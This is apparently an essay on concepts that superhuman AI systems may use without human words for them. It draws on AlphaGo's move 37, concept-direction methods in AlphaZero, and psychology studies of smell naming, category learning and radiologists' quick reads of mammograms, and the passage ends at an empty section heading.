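# Unnamed, Tacit and Humanly Inaccessible Concepts in Superhuman AI Systems

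## What is a vocabulary gap between people and machines, and what are its three kinds?

A vocabulary gap exists when a machine uses a concept for which people have no word. These gaps matter most in superhuman AI systems, which perform a given task better than the best people, because part of their advantage may come from such concepts. Researchers who study the inside of an AI system usually look for concepts they can already name, such as king safety in a chess program or sentiment in a language model, and this kind of search misses any concept that nobody has named.

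The stock example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally above an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. This is routine against a stone on the third line, but it looks wasteful against one on the fourth because it seems to give the opponent a wide strip of territory along the side.

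In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to the move. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but he changed his mind, and Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

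### What people lacked at move 37

Go players already had a name for the move. On the day of the game, a poster in the Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* described it as a shoulder hit on a fourth-line stone. Some players could also understand it. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised the DeepMind team, was puzzled too, but by his own account he needed only about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the 18 that AlphaGo had already played. Within a day, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf explained the move in ordinary Go terms. Kierulf wrote in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016) that the shoulder hit made sense of two earlier moves, the odd-looking 15th and the 29th, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

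The figure of 1 in 10,000 is an estimate of how often a strong human would play the move, as Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. It came from one of AlphaGo's networks, which had learned to imitate people from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. The figure therefore measures human habit, not how alien the idea was. Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win and which he found using human concepts.

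AlphaGo chose each move, including move 37, by searching ahead through possible continuations. The imitation network suggested moves to try, and a value network scored the resulting positions. The value network had learned to predict the winner from 30 million games that the program played against itself. A faster, cruder network also played some positions out to the end for a second estimate. The imitation network gave move 37 almost no weight, so other parts of the program must have raised its ranking. People may have missed the move because they couldn't calculate as far ahead as the search did. Or the value network may have been responding to a pattern on the board that no player had ever picked out, which would mean that people lacked a concept.

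*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) cautiously favors the second reading. It suggests that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" behind the move, which nobody has yet understood. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a newer Go program, would have inserted one exchange of moves and then played the same shoulder hit. The move is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of AlphaGo's training. But KataGo also combines a network with search, so its choice of the same move fits either reading.

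### What counts as a concept

To say whether AlphaGo had a concept that people lacked, we need a definition of a concept that doesn't require a word for it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about teaching chess grandmasters ideas from a DeepMind chess program, but it also defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps to solve some task, and "unit" means that it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. The paper gives the example of a beak. Someone who has grasped what a beak is can pick out beaks on birds they have never seen before.

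They turn this into a test by asking whether one agent can transfer the concept to another and thereby help it with a task. The second agent may be a person or another program, so a concept can qualify even if no person can learn it, as long as another program can learn it and do better at the task. A concept in this sense is a reusable distinction, so one brilliant move is not enough to establish one. Showing that a concept lies behind move 37 would take a family of other positions in which the same idea works.

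How can a network hold a concept without a word? It processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the input into a long list of numbers, its activations. One late layer of AlphaZero, the chess program in question, has 16,384 of them. Such a list fixes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers, and a concept can be a direction in that space: the more strongly an input shows the concept, the further along the direction its point lies. To read off how far, one multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products:

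score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

Here the z's are the activations and the v's are the weights that define the direction. In a toy network with three activations, a picture of a robin might produce (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and a picture of a bat (0.1, 0.7, 0.9). The weights (1, −1, 0) give the robin a score of 0.8 and the bat −0.6. That direction separates the two animals and might represent "beak". The third activation is high for both, perhaps because both have wings, and its weight of zero leaves it out of the score.

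We can find those weights from a set of contrasting examples alone, without the word "beak". Schut and colleagues took their examples from AlphaZero's own search. They paired the line of play that the search selected with lines it rejected, and looked for weights that score the selected line higher. To express minimality mathematically, they sought the weights that do this with the smallest sum of absolute values, which pushes many of the weights to zero.

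The method assumes that networks store concepts as straight directions. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and defend it by citing a good deal of work in which it has held up. The method would miss any concept that a network encodes in a more complicated way, so a list of directions is best read as a partial list of the network's concepts.

### The sets M and H

Schut and colleagues use H for the set of human concepts, together with the knowledge and abilities that go with them, and M for the machine's. Some concepts are in both sets, and others are only in H. This section is about M minus H, the concepts that a machine represents and people do not. Schut and colleagues' leading example is move 37.

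The overlap between human and machine concepts is less clear-cut than a diagram of two circles suggests. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a language model whose activation tracked the positive or negative tone of a text reasonably well, and they called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that it tracks something systematically different from human sentiment, and that the familiar label makes this easy to forget. They expect the same of most concepts that seem to be shared. If they are right, people already use ordinary words to label some of the concepts in M minus H.

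M minus H also differs from the vocabulary gap, though the two often occur together. M minus H depends on which concepts people represent, while the vocabulary gap depends on which ones they have words for. Suppose a player studies a program's games until the same kind of move feels right at the right moment, but still cannot say what those moments have in common. The concept is now in H, but the vocabulary gap remains because the player has no word for it.

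A machine can also surprise people without using a new concept. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman skill: computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people do not possess. They group the last two as "superhuman knowledge". This suits their purposes, but it puts many cases into M minus H where no word is missing. These cases are better called new uses of known concepts, because the machine combines familiar concepts in an unfamiliar way or gives them different weights. Deeper search over familiar concepts belongs here too. A corrected rule of thumb or more calculation would help people with such moves more than a new word would.

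Much of what people said about AlphaGo at the time was about moves that human players had ruled out. Google wrote that it finds solutions that humans "either have been trained not to play or would not consider". Google DeepMind (2017) said its greatest strength was its lack of preconceptions, and quoted the professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that AlphaGo's play made players feel freer and that no move was impossible any longer. Players could say this after dropping a prohibition, without having learned a new distinction. Together with Fan Hui's ten seconds and Kierulf's next-day account, these remarks suggest that move 37, the most famous illustration of a vocabulary gap, may not be one, because a new use of known concepts explains it at least as well as a new concept does.

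### Two questions, three kinds

When a machine uses a concept that has no human word, the word may be missing for different reasons. We can tell these reasons apart by asking whether people can learn to apply the concept reliably, and whether one person can teach it to another in words alone, without examples or corrected practice.

| Case | Can people learn to apply it? | Can they teach it by words alone? | Everyday example |
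|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed concept | Yes | Yes | Scrolling on through bad news long after one meant to stop, before anyone had coined "doomscroll" |
| Tacit concept | Yes | No | A friend's voice on the telephone |
| Inaccessible concept | No | No | The ultraviolet markings on petals that bees see, for the naked eye |
| A written rule too long to use | No | The rule, yes; its use, no | Which side wins any given checkers position |

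An unnamed concept is one that people could describe and use but have not yet named. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of "doomscroll", a new word with a fairly precise meaning. People with the habit could have explained it in a sentence before the word existed. They also mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warm and cosy sociability, which English speakers understand well enough when it is explained in a few more words.

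Even a longer explanation does not convey a tacit concept. Most people recognise a friend's voice within a word or two, and a stranger can learn to do the same by hearing it a few times. But no description, however detailed, would let that stranger pick the voice out from those of twenty other people of the same age and accent.

An inaccessible concept is structure that people cannot learn to use. The example in the table is somewhat weak because the obstacle is human eyesight, not intellect. There is no clean everyday example of a concept beyond human intellect, perhaps because anyone who could describe one would already understand much of it.

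The last row is unusual because its rules can be stated in full, yet people cannot use them. Computers have solved checkers exactly, as Dean notes, but nobody can memorise the solution and play from it. The rule for perfect play in Go fits in a sentence: work back from the end of every possible game, assuming that each side always picks its best move. No person or computer can follow it, because a game runs to about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each. That makes a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ positions, against an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Neural networks also belong in this row. Anyone who has a model can write out every multiplication that leads to an output. Hewitt and colleagues remark that this is as complete a program of the network's behaviour as one could hope for, yet nobody regards having it as understanding the network. Since people cannot learn to use such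 rules, they count as inaccessible, but only in practice, because the obstacle is time and working memory, and better aids might remove it.

A coined word can close the gap for an unnamed concept, but it only labels a tacit or humanly inaccessible one. Hewitt and colleagues concede much of the objection that there is no real gap as long as existing words can be combined into a description. They allow that any concept may have a description, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one, and that a short word mainly makes the concept easier to refer to and to combine with others. This is right for unnamed concepts but not for the friend's voice, which a description fails to convey. They also acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

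### Relative to whom, when and with what

None of the answers in the table holds for everybody. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. They imagine a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and a language model that works out that player's zone and chooses puzzles to fit it. Another player would need a different route to the same concept, or might have none. Schut and colleagues recruited world champions for this reason. Fan Hui's ten seconds came after a career in Go and months of work alongside AlphaGo, and a beginner looking at the same board might not see what he saw.

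Whether people can grasp a concept depends as much on their time and tools as on their talent. Schut and colleagues think it plausible that their grandmasters would have got further without a fixed time budget. The right tool can also make an inaccessible concept accessible quickly. For example, a camera with an ultraviolet filter lets anyone see and describe the ultraviolet markings on a petal. Kim and colleagues add that much of what a machine could teach may exceed the capacity of the individual talking to it, which leaves open what a group could learn with notes and a few years. Any claim that a concept is inaccessible therefore has to specify the people, the time and the aids. "In practice" means with the time and aids now available, while "in principle" means with any time and any aids, which is far harder to support.

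Machine concepts change too. Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that the gap will close by itself as models grow, since the overlap between M and H has grown quickly as language models improved. They reply that the gap will probably widen again once machines pass human performance, because people by definition do not yet know how to do what they cannot do. This argument shows a gap in ability, but whether there is also a gap in concepts depends on how much of the extra ability comes from search and from new uses of old concepts, which is also uncertain for move 37.

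The distinction matters in practice for AI systems with a concept layer, or concept bottleneck. Each unit in this layer stands for a concept that people have chosen and labelled, and the model's predictions pass through the layer. A bird classifier, for example, might first score beak shape and wing colour, then name the species from those scores. Designers can add an unnamed concept to the layer once somebody has described it, and a tacit concept if people who can apply it label enough examples. Nobody can supply labels for an inaccessible concept, so whatever it contributes to the task is either lost or reaches the output by some other path.

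## When is a concept merely unnamed, and what does a name add?

People can notice a pattern, and even organise against it, before anyone has a word for it. The best-known case comes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job in Cornell University's nuclear physics department because a professor kept making unwanted sexual advances. When a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years, Wood was "at a loss" to describe it (Susan Brownmiller, quoted in Willis's article on coercive control). Activists took up the case and planned a speak-out, a public meeting at which women would talk about such experiences. They needed a name for the behaviour to advertise the event, and someone suggested "sexual harassment".

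Fricker calls Wood's predicament a hermeneutical injustice, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains as a gap in shared interpretive resources that puts someone at an unfair disadvantage. Fricker presents the gap as a missing concept, but the order of events fits a missing word better. The activists had agreed to meet about a kind of behaviour before they named it, so they could already identify and discuss it in ordinary words. Some critics add that women of colour had long been resisting harassment at work, which Fricker leaves out. Wood may have been worse off than the activists. She knew what the professor had done, but an official given only a list of incidents might not see that they added up to a good reason for leaving a job.

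The new name helped partly because people already knew what harassment was. Maitra (2018), in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, argues that such labels let people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already recognise, but also that the labels distort. One can see this in "harassment", which suggests repeated pestering, though a single act by a superior can be serious enough to count.

### Smells with and without names

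A language can also lack words for something its speakers meet every day. English has few words for smells themselves, so people mention the source ("like a banana") or say whether they like the smell. The German physiologist Hans Henning concluded in 1916 that nobody could abstract a common smell from different things the way anyone can abstract white from jasmine and milk. Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, tested this with speakers of Jahai, the language of a hunter-gatherer people who live along the border between Malaysia and Thailand. Jahai has about a dozen verbs for kinds of smell. One, *cŋɛs*, covers the stinging smell of petrol, smoke and bat droppings.

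Majid and Burenhult asked ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age to name 12 scratch-and-sniff smells, such as cinnamon, turpentine and soap, and 80 colour chips. They measured agreement as roughly the chance that two randomly chosen answers use the same word. The Jahai agreed about smells as much as they did about colours. The Americans agreed far less than the Jahai about smells, even though all 12 were familiar to them and not to the Jahai. They weren't poor at naming in general, since they agreed more than the Jahai about colours. Jahai descriptions of a smell averaged 4.6 letters, and American ones averaged 66. One American who smelled cinnamon struggled for some time to name it before settling on "Big Red gum".

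Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018), in *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, ran a larger study with 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers. They used 37 single-molecule smells that people do not clearly associate with any one source. The Jahai gave 22 different answers, and the Dutch gave 707. Jahai speakers began to answer after about 2 seconds, and Dutch speakers after more than 13.

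The researchers also filmed the participants' faces and concluded that both groups had the same first emotional reactions and differed only in the words they used. The match was fairly loose. For six of the 11 facial movements, how often a smell provoked the movement in one group correlated with how often it did so in the other, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.52. A wrinkled nose also shows only that someone dislikes a smell, not whether a Dutch speaker notices what petrol and bat droppings have in common.

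A few Jahai smell concepts already have rough English equivalents. One of the verbs, for example, is close to "musty". Others may be merely unnamed in English, but neither study tested this by giving English or Dutch speakers a translation, such as Majid and Burenhult's "to have a stinging smell" for *cŋɛs*, and asking them to sort new smells. If newcomers could do that from the translation alone, English would lack only the word. If they needed months of smelling things alongside Jahai speakers, the concept would be tacit for them.

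### What a label does for the learner

A name might also help people learn the concept. In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) had participants play explorers on another planet and learn which of 16 aliens to approach and which to avoid. One kind had flatter bases and a subtle ridge on the head, while the other had rounder bases and smoother heads. After each response, a bell or a buzz signalled whether it was right. Some participants then also read or heard a made-up name for that kind of alien, "leebish" or "grecious", which added no information because the bell or buzz had already revealed the category. In the second experiment, with 75 participants, the groups with labels learned faster than both a group without them and a group that saw each alien move up or down to show where its kind lived.

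This effect may not be robust. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of ‘Language is not Just for Talking’*, repeated the second experiment online with 76 adults and found no sign that labels sped up learning. People who heard the labels were right about 5 percentage points more often than people without labels, and people who read them about 4 points less often, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) report the same failure in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*

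Kaicher suggests that the online setting may have mattered, since the participants did worse overall than the original students. The analysis was also a weak test of learning speed, because it treated each person's scores in the nine blocks of trials as if they came from nine different people. All the variation between people therefore counted as noise, which could have hidden a modest effect.

In *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning* (Mertens, Colunga and Kim, 2025), 41 students learned to sort aliens by the angle of the stripes in their eyes. Accuracy rose faster with spoken labels, but the labels made no reliable difference to accuracy overall or in any single block. The researchers chose stripe angle because labels had previously helped people sort by angle but not by stripe spacing. Mertens and Colunga (2024) cite an experiment in which labels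 made learning worse when people had to sort objects by texture and ignore shape.

The evidence is stronger for names of the features from which people build a category. In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) showed 50 people circles made of three coloured slices, where the colour of one particular slice always gave the category. Half the participants saw colours with common names, such as blue and orange. The other half saw colours that people call by many different names, such as a yellowish brown whose most popular name, "mustard", made up only 7% of answers in a large naming survey. The rule was equally simple for both groups, but over 24 trials, participants with easily named colours were right 84.0% of the time, against 67.7% for the others. In a second run, the hard-to-name colours in the crucial slice were easier to tell apart by eye than the easily named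 ones. Participants with easily named colours were still more accurate, but the gap was smaller (82.7% against 75.0%).

Another of the seven experiments used tangrams, figures made of triangles and other simple shapes. Upright, one of them looked like a duck to 36% of people. When it was turned on its side, the most common answer was "high heel", at 9%. Among 119 participants, those who learned with upright shapes were right 72.2% of the time, and those who learned with the same shapes rotated were right 64.4% of the time. Rotation keeps the lines and angles the same, but it makes a shape less meaningful as well as harder to name, and Zettersten and Lupyan acknowledge that they can't rule out meaning as the cause of the difference. They also don't know whether people were silently using the names. A mild verbal distraction left the benefit intact, so years of naming things may instead have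 changed how people see them.

Zettersten and colleagues (2023) found the same benefit in adults and a weaker one in children aged four to six. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words also did better with the hard-to-name colours. This is consistent with words helping, although these children may simply learn quickly.

Zettersten and Lupyan explain this by suggesting that a short label makes it easier to form a guess. A learner can more readily think "it is about redness" than "it is about that pinkish-purplish color". On this view, a name is most useful for building further thoughts. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) makes the same point about number words. Few people could invent them, but nearly everyone learns them easily, and people who lack them struggle with exact quantities even in a society full of numbers.

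### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues similarly treat understanding an AI system as a problem of communication, in which people and the machine must be able to refer to each other's concepts. Chess players discuss each other's games with words such as "fork" and "pin", which came out of shared games and long discussion. Hewitt and colleagues expect that people will need to build such a vocabulary to discuss AlphaZero's play.

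They also want the words to be new, for a reason similar to Maitra's worry about borrowed labels. A new label for the sentiment neuron, such as "sentiment-M" (M for machine), would remind researchers that the neuron may not match human sentiment.

A good word for such a concept needs the right level of abstraction. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. The remark that AlphaZero will give up material for a positional advantage is too broad in the same way, because it gives people little basis for trusting or controlling the program. People also need occasions to reuse the word, or it will disappear. It should combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". The concept also has to lie within the learner's zone of proximal development, so a word that helps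 a grandmaster may be useless to a club player.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a name is useful even if existing words can describe the concept. They ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one at every mention. Talk would be slow, and nobody could form "houseboat". Their example addresses the objection that existing words are enough, since people often extend their knowledge by combining what they already know into a longer description. On this view, researchers need better ways to translate machine concepts into plain language, and a concept that resists translation is one that nobody understands anyway.

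In the smell studies, the Dutch speakers used hundreds of different descriptions, so a listener could not easily have told when two descriptions meant the same smell. A group could avoid this problem by agreeing on one fixed description and always repeating it. Lawyers, who care more than most people about exact descriptions, instead write the description once at the start of the contract, attach a term to it and use the term from then on. Researchers have also begun to train new words into language models, which tests the proposal more directly.

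### When a name pays for itself

Suppose that a concept takes 40 words to describe and that a team refers to it 100 times. Repeating the description costs 4,000 words. A one-word name costs 100 words plus whatever it takes to teach it. If reading out the description once is enough, the total is 140 words, and if the team needs a 400-word lesson with examples, it is 500. For a description of d words, n uses and a lesson of T words, the name is cheaper when

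n × d > n + T, which means n > T / (d − 1)

With a 40-word lesson, the name pays from the second use. With a 400-word lesson it pays from the eleventh.

The result depends on whether the listeners already know the name. If each of the 100 uses reaches a different person who needs the 40-word description first, each use takes 41 words, for a total of 4,100, slightly more than the 4,000 needed without the name. This is why people who work together develop jargon, and why a researcher who mentions a machine concept once, to strangers, should describe it instead of naming it.

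Names shorten descriptions far more when concepts build on one another. If each new concept refers to two earlier ones, the description without names at least doubles at every step, growing from 40 words to 1,280 in five steps. With names, each definition can stay at about 40 words. Nobody can hold a 1,280-word description in mind while thinking about something else, so the objection that existing words are enough fails in practice for such concepts, even if it is right in principle.

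A name can hide a misunderstanding, which a count of words doesn't measure. Two people who use the same word may not notice for years that they mean different things by it, though they would often notice if they each spelled out their meaning in 40 words.

### The mark of an unnamed concept

A concept is merely unnamed if a newcomer can apply it from a description in existing words. How useful a name would be is weak evidence of this. A researcher can test it by giving the newcomer the description without examples, asking them to classify new cases mixed with near misses, and comparing their answers with those of people who already use the concept. The concept of sexual harassment largely passes, because someone who had never heard the term could sort most cases correctly after reading a paragraph, although people would still argue over the borderline ones. Other candidates, such as a tumour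 feature that was named only after a model had found it, need the same test, because having a name doesn't show that the description works.

"Existing words" means words the newcomer already knows. A description of a chess idea that relies on "fork" and "pin" would work for a club player but not for someone who has never played. A description can also convey only part of a concept. If guessing gives 50%, newcomers with the description reach 70%, and experienced users reach 95%, then newcomers will have to learn the rest, if they can, from examples and practice.

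## What makes expert perceptual knowledge tacit, and how much of it can be put into words?

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, gave the name "tacit knowledge" to the part of a concept that a description leaves out. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that most people can pick a friend's face out of a large crowd but can't say how they do it.

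Polanyi himself raised the objection that people can communicate a face if they are given the means. Police forces had begun to use collections of pictured noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a fair likeness of a suspect. Polanyi allowed that a witness can communicate a face this way without describing it, but answered that the witness still has to match remembered features to the pictures, and cannot say how.

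Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student listening to an expert discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the expert seems to be making things up. After some weeks of new pictures and more commentary, the student begins to see what the expert is talking about. The commentary helps only someone who is also looking at the pictures.

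### Unsaid or unsayable

Experts leave their skills unexplained for several reasons, which the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He calls knowledge "relational" tacit knowledge when people could state it but have not, because they keep it secret, assume everyone has it or don't realise it matters. Collins had studied laboratories that tried to repeat the work of Vladimir Braginsky's team in Moscow, which measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. Western physicists could not match the results and grew suspicious of them, until they made the measurements with the Russians.

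Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains. Physicists can write down equations for how a cyclist stays upright, and engineers can build a machine that follows them, but a person on a bicycle has no time to calculate. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. To cycle through a particular city's traffic, a person needs a sense of what its drivers expect. Newcomers pick this up by living there, and Collins could not see how anyone would write it all down.

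Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but happens not to have been, so its concepts are unnamed rather than tacit in the sense used here. Tacit perceptual concepts are mostly somatic, though some may also be partly collective. For example, whether a faint shadow justifies calling a patient back depends on what a radiologist's colleagues would think of a missed cancer.

Much of what experts leave out is relational, meaning that it could be put into words. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts* (Sullivan, Yates and colleagues, 2014) describes three surgeons who were filmed teaching an emergency operation that opens an airway through the neck. On average, they left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions on a full list of steps. In interviews afterwards, they mentioned 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewers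 pressed them with structured questions. The researchers had compiled the list from interviews with surgeons, so somebody had put every missing step into words. Omissions like these therefore reveal little about what cannot be put into words.

### Pointing at a shade

Some of what people perceive may be hard to put into words simply because perception is more fine-grained than language. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people can tell apart more shades than they have colour concepts for, so seeing gives them information that their concepts do not capture. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that people have a concept for every shade they can see, because they can look at a sample and think "that shade". He added that the person must be able to recognise the shade again, at least for a short while after the sample has gone.

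Sean Kelly's *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001) challenges McDowell's condition by arguing that a person can see exactly which shade a paint chip has and yet be unable to pick it out again. If Kelly is right, the finest perceptual distinctions don't meet the condition.

McDowell and Gareth Evans disagree about when people have a concept that they can point to but not describe. For McDowell, the concept exists as soon as someone can attend to a sample and retain what they saw. For Evans, noticing a difference is not enough, and a learner may need practice before a fleeting impression becomes a concept. Defining a concept as a reusable distinction that one person can pass to another favours a middle position. "That shade", said while pointing to a colour card, counts as a concept as long as the card survives, because anyone can use the card to match the shade elsewhere. Without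 the card, it counts only for people who can remember the shade.

A single sample works well for colour because people know to attend to the colour. Prototypes of a less familiar concept are more ambiguous. Ten chess positions that illustrate one idea will have dozens of other things in common, and a student who hears "that kind of move" may settle on the wrong one. The student can discover the mistake through feedback on new cases.

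### Rules that nobody can use by eye

Psychologists can build categories that people learn without being able to state a useful rule. *Human Category Learning* (2005), by F. Gregory Ashby and W. Todd Maddox, reviews many such experiments. In a typical one, participants sort striped patches into category A or B and hear after each choice whether they were right. The stripes vary in width and tilt. In the easy version, the category depends only on width, and patches with wide stripes belong to A. In the harder version, called information integration, the category depends on width and tilt together.

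Suppose that width w and tilt t each run from 0 to 1, with all combinations equally common, and that a patch belongs to A whenever

w > t

A patch with width w = 0.7 and tilt t = 0.4 is an A, but one with w = 0.7 and t = 0.9 is a B. Someone who ignores tilt and answers A whenever w is above 0.5 will be right 75% of the time. To do better, people have to weigh width against tilt, which they can learn to do over several hundred trials.

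The rule is short, but a person looking at a patch can't use it, because people don't see width and tilt in common units. Judging whether a patch is "wider than it is tilted" would take a ruler and a protractor. When researchers say that such a category has no verbal rule, they mean that it has none a person could apply by eye.

In *Observational versus feedback training*, Ashby, Maddox and Bohil (2002) found that people learned these categories better when they guessed first and then got feedback than when they saw the correct label before each example. The order made little difference for categories with a simple rule. They took this difference as evidence for a separate learning system that works without words. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015) disagreed in *Feedback can be superior to observational training*. When they matched the two kinds of category more closely for difficulty and number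 of relevant dimensions, feedback helped about equally with both. Feedback also helps people learn things that can be put into words, so its benefit alone is weak evidence that a concept is tacit, whether people have one learning system or two.

### Descriptions that get in the way

Trying to describe something sometimes makes it harder to recognize later. In *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had people watch a film of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Later, 38% of those who had described the face picked the robber from a set of photographs, compared with 64% of the others.

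The effect is real but usually smaller. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna and colleagues, 2014) covers two large sets of replications. When people described the face straight after the film, they were 4 percentage points less likely than the control group to identify the robber. When they described it 20 minutes later, shortly before the test, the difference was 16 points. Every set of photographs included the robber, so describing the face might only have made people more reluctant to choose anyone. *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups* (Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, 2018) added sets without the culprit and found that describing the face late made people worse at telling the right face from the wrong ones, but describing it early did not.

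In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested whether describing a wine makes it harder to recognize later. Participants tasted a red wine and later tried to pick it out from several others. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in those who drank wine regularly but had no training. People who hardly drank wine had little perceptual skill to disrupt, and trained experts had the vocabulary to describe what they tasted. Melcher and Schooler concluded that describing a wine impairs recognition when people's ability to taste exceeds their ability to describe what they taste.

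These experiments concern memory for one face or one wine, whereas a concept has to apply to new cases. They suggest that everyday words convey some perceptual information poorly, and the wine experts' results suggest that a trained vocabulary can convey more of it.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks wrong to them before they have found anything in it. The psychologist Karla Evans and her colleagues tested this in 2013. They showed 55 radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds and asked how abnormal each one looked. Half of the cases contained subtle cancers. The researchers measured performance with a score called d′ ("d-prime"):

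d′ = z(share of abnormal cases called abnormal) − z(share of normal cases called abnormal)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 means about 69% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer, and radiologists who read mammograms at their normal pace reach 2.5 to 3, or roughly 90%. After a glimpse, the radiologists had a d′ of around 1. People without training did no better than chance after a quarter of a second. When 15 of the radiologists clicked on a blank outline to show where the abnormality was, 15% of their clicks were correct, which was not reliably better than chance.

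*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four more experiments with 49 radiologists. When the radiologists saw both breasts for half a second, their d′ was 1.14. Their clicks hit the abnormality 21% of the time, compared with 18% for random clicks. They could even distinguish the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in her other breast from the breast of a woman without cancer, with a d′ of 0.59.

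The radiologists seemed to rely on fine texture. Their d′ was 0.97 when the researchers removed the coarse patterns from the images, and 0.26 when only the coarse patterns were left. Small patches of lesion-free tissue from women with cancer, each about an eighth of a breast, gave a d′ between 0.33 and 0.40. If the patches provide independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of their number, so eight would give between √8 × 0.33 = 0.93 and √8 × 0.40 = 1.13. This is close to what radiologists achieved with a whole breast, which is consistent with a weak signal throughout the tissue.

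In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 radiologists mammograms that had been read as normal but came from women who later developed cancer. The radiologists rated these as more abnormal than mammograms from women who stayed healthy.

Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, dispute the claim that radiologists detect an abnormality without knowing where it is. They point out that readers may have some information about location even if they don't reliably beat chance. In their experiment, 12 experienced readers viewed mammograms of single breasts, half of which contained a mass. In dense breasts, where masses are hard to see, readers who had correctly reported a mass after viewing the image for a quarter of a second clicked on it 10.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for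 random clicks. Counting near misses, the figures were 20.4% and 9.1%. Correct reports with a wrong location were no more common in these dense breasts than lucky guesses would produce. Their objection is weaker against the results from the healthy breast, which contained no mass to locate. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) suggests that there are probably two signals, one tied to a place and one spread across the image.

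The cue matters more than its location for how much expert knowledge can be put into words, because a radiologist could know exactly where to look and still be unable to say what looks wrong there. The skill also doesn't seem to depend on seeing the image only briefly. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, radiologists did about as well with half a second as with unlimited time, and untrained people stayed at chance either way.

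The bigger problem is that people must be able to apply a tacit concept reliably, and radiologists' first impression of a mammogram barely meets that requirement. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated half-second views of the same mammograms on two occasions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.75 counts as good, agreement between radiologists was 0.31, and none of the 39 reached 0.75 even with their own earlier ratings.

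It may also be possible to describe the signal with a formula. According to *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, texture measurements that a computer takes from a mammogram can predict how abnormal it will look to a radiologist. People could write down such a formula, like the rule about width and tilt, but could not use it by eye. None of these experiments tried to teach newcomers the signal by describing the texture, so it is still unknown whether words would work.

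### Sexing day-old chicks

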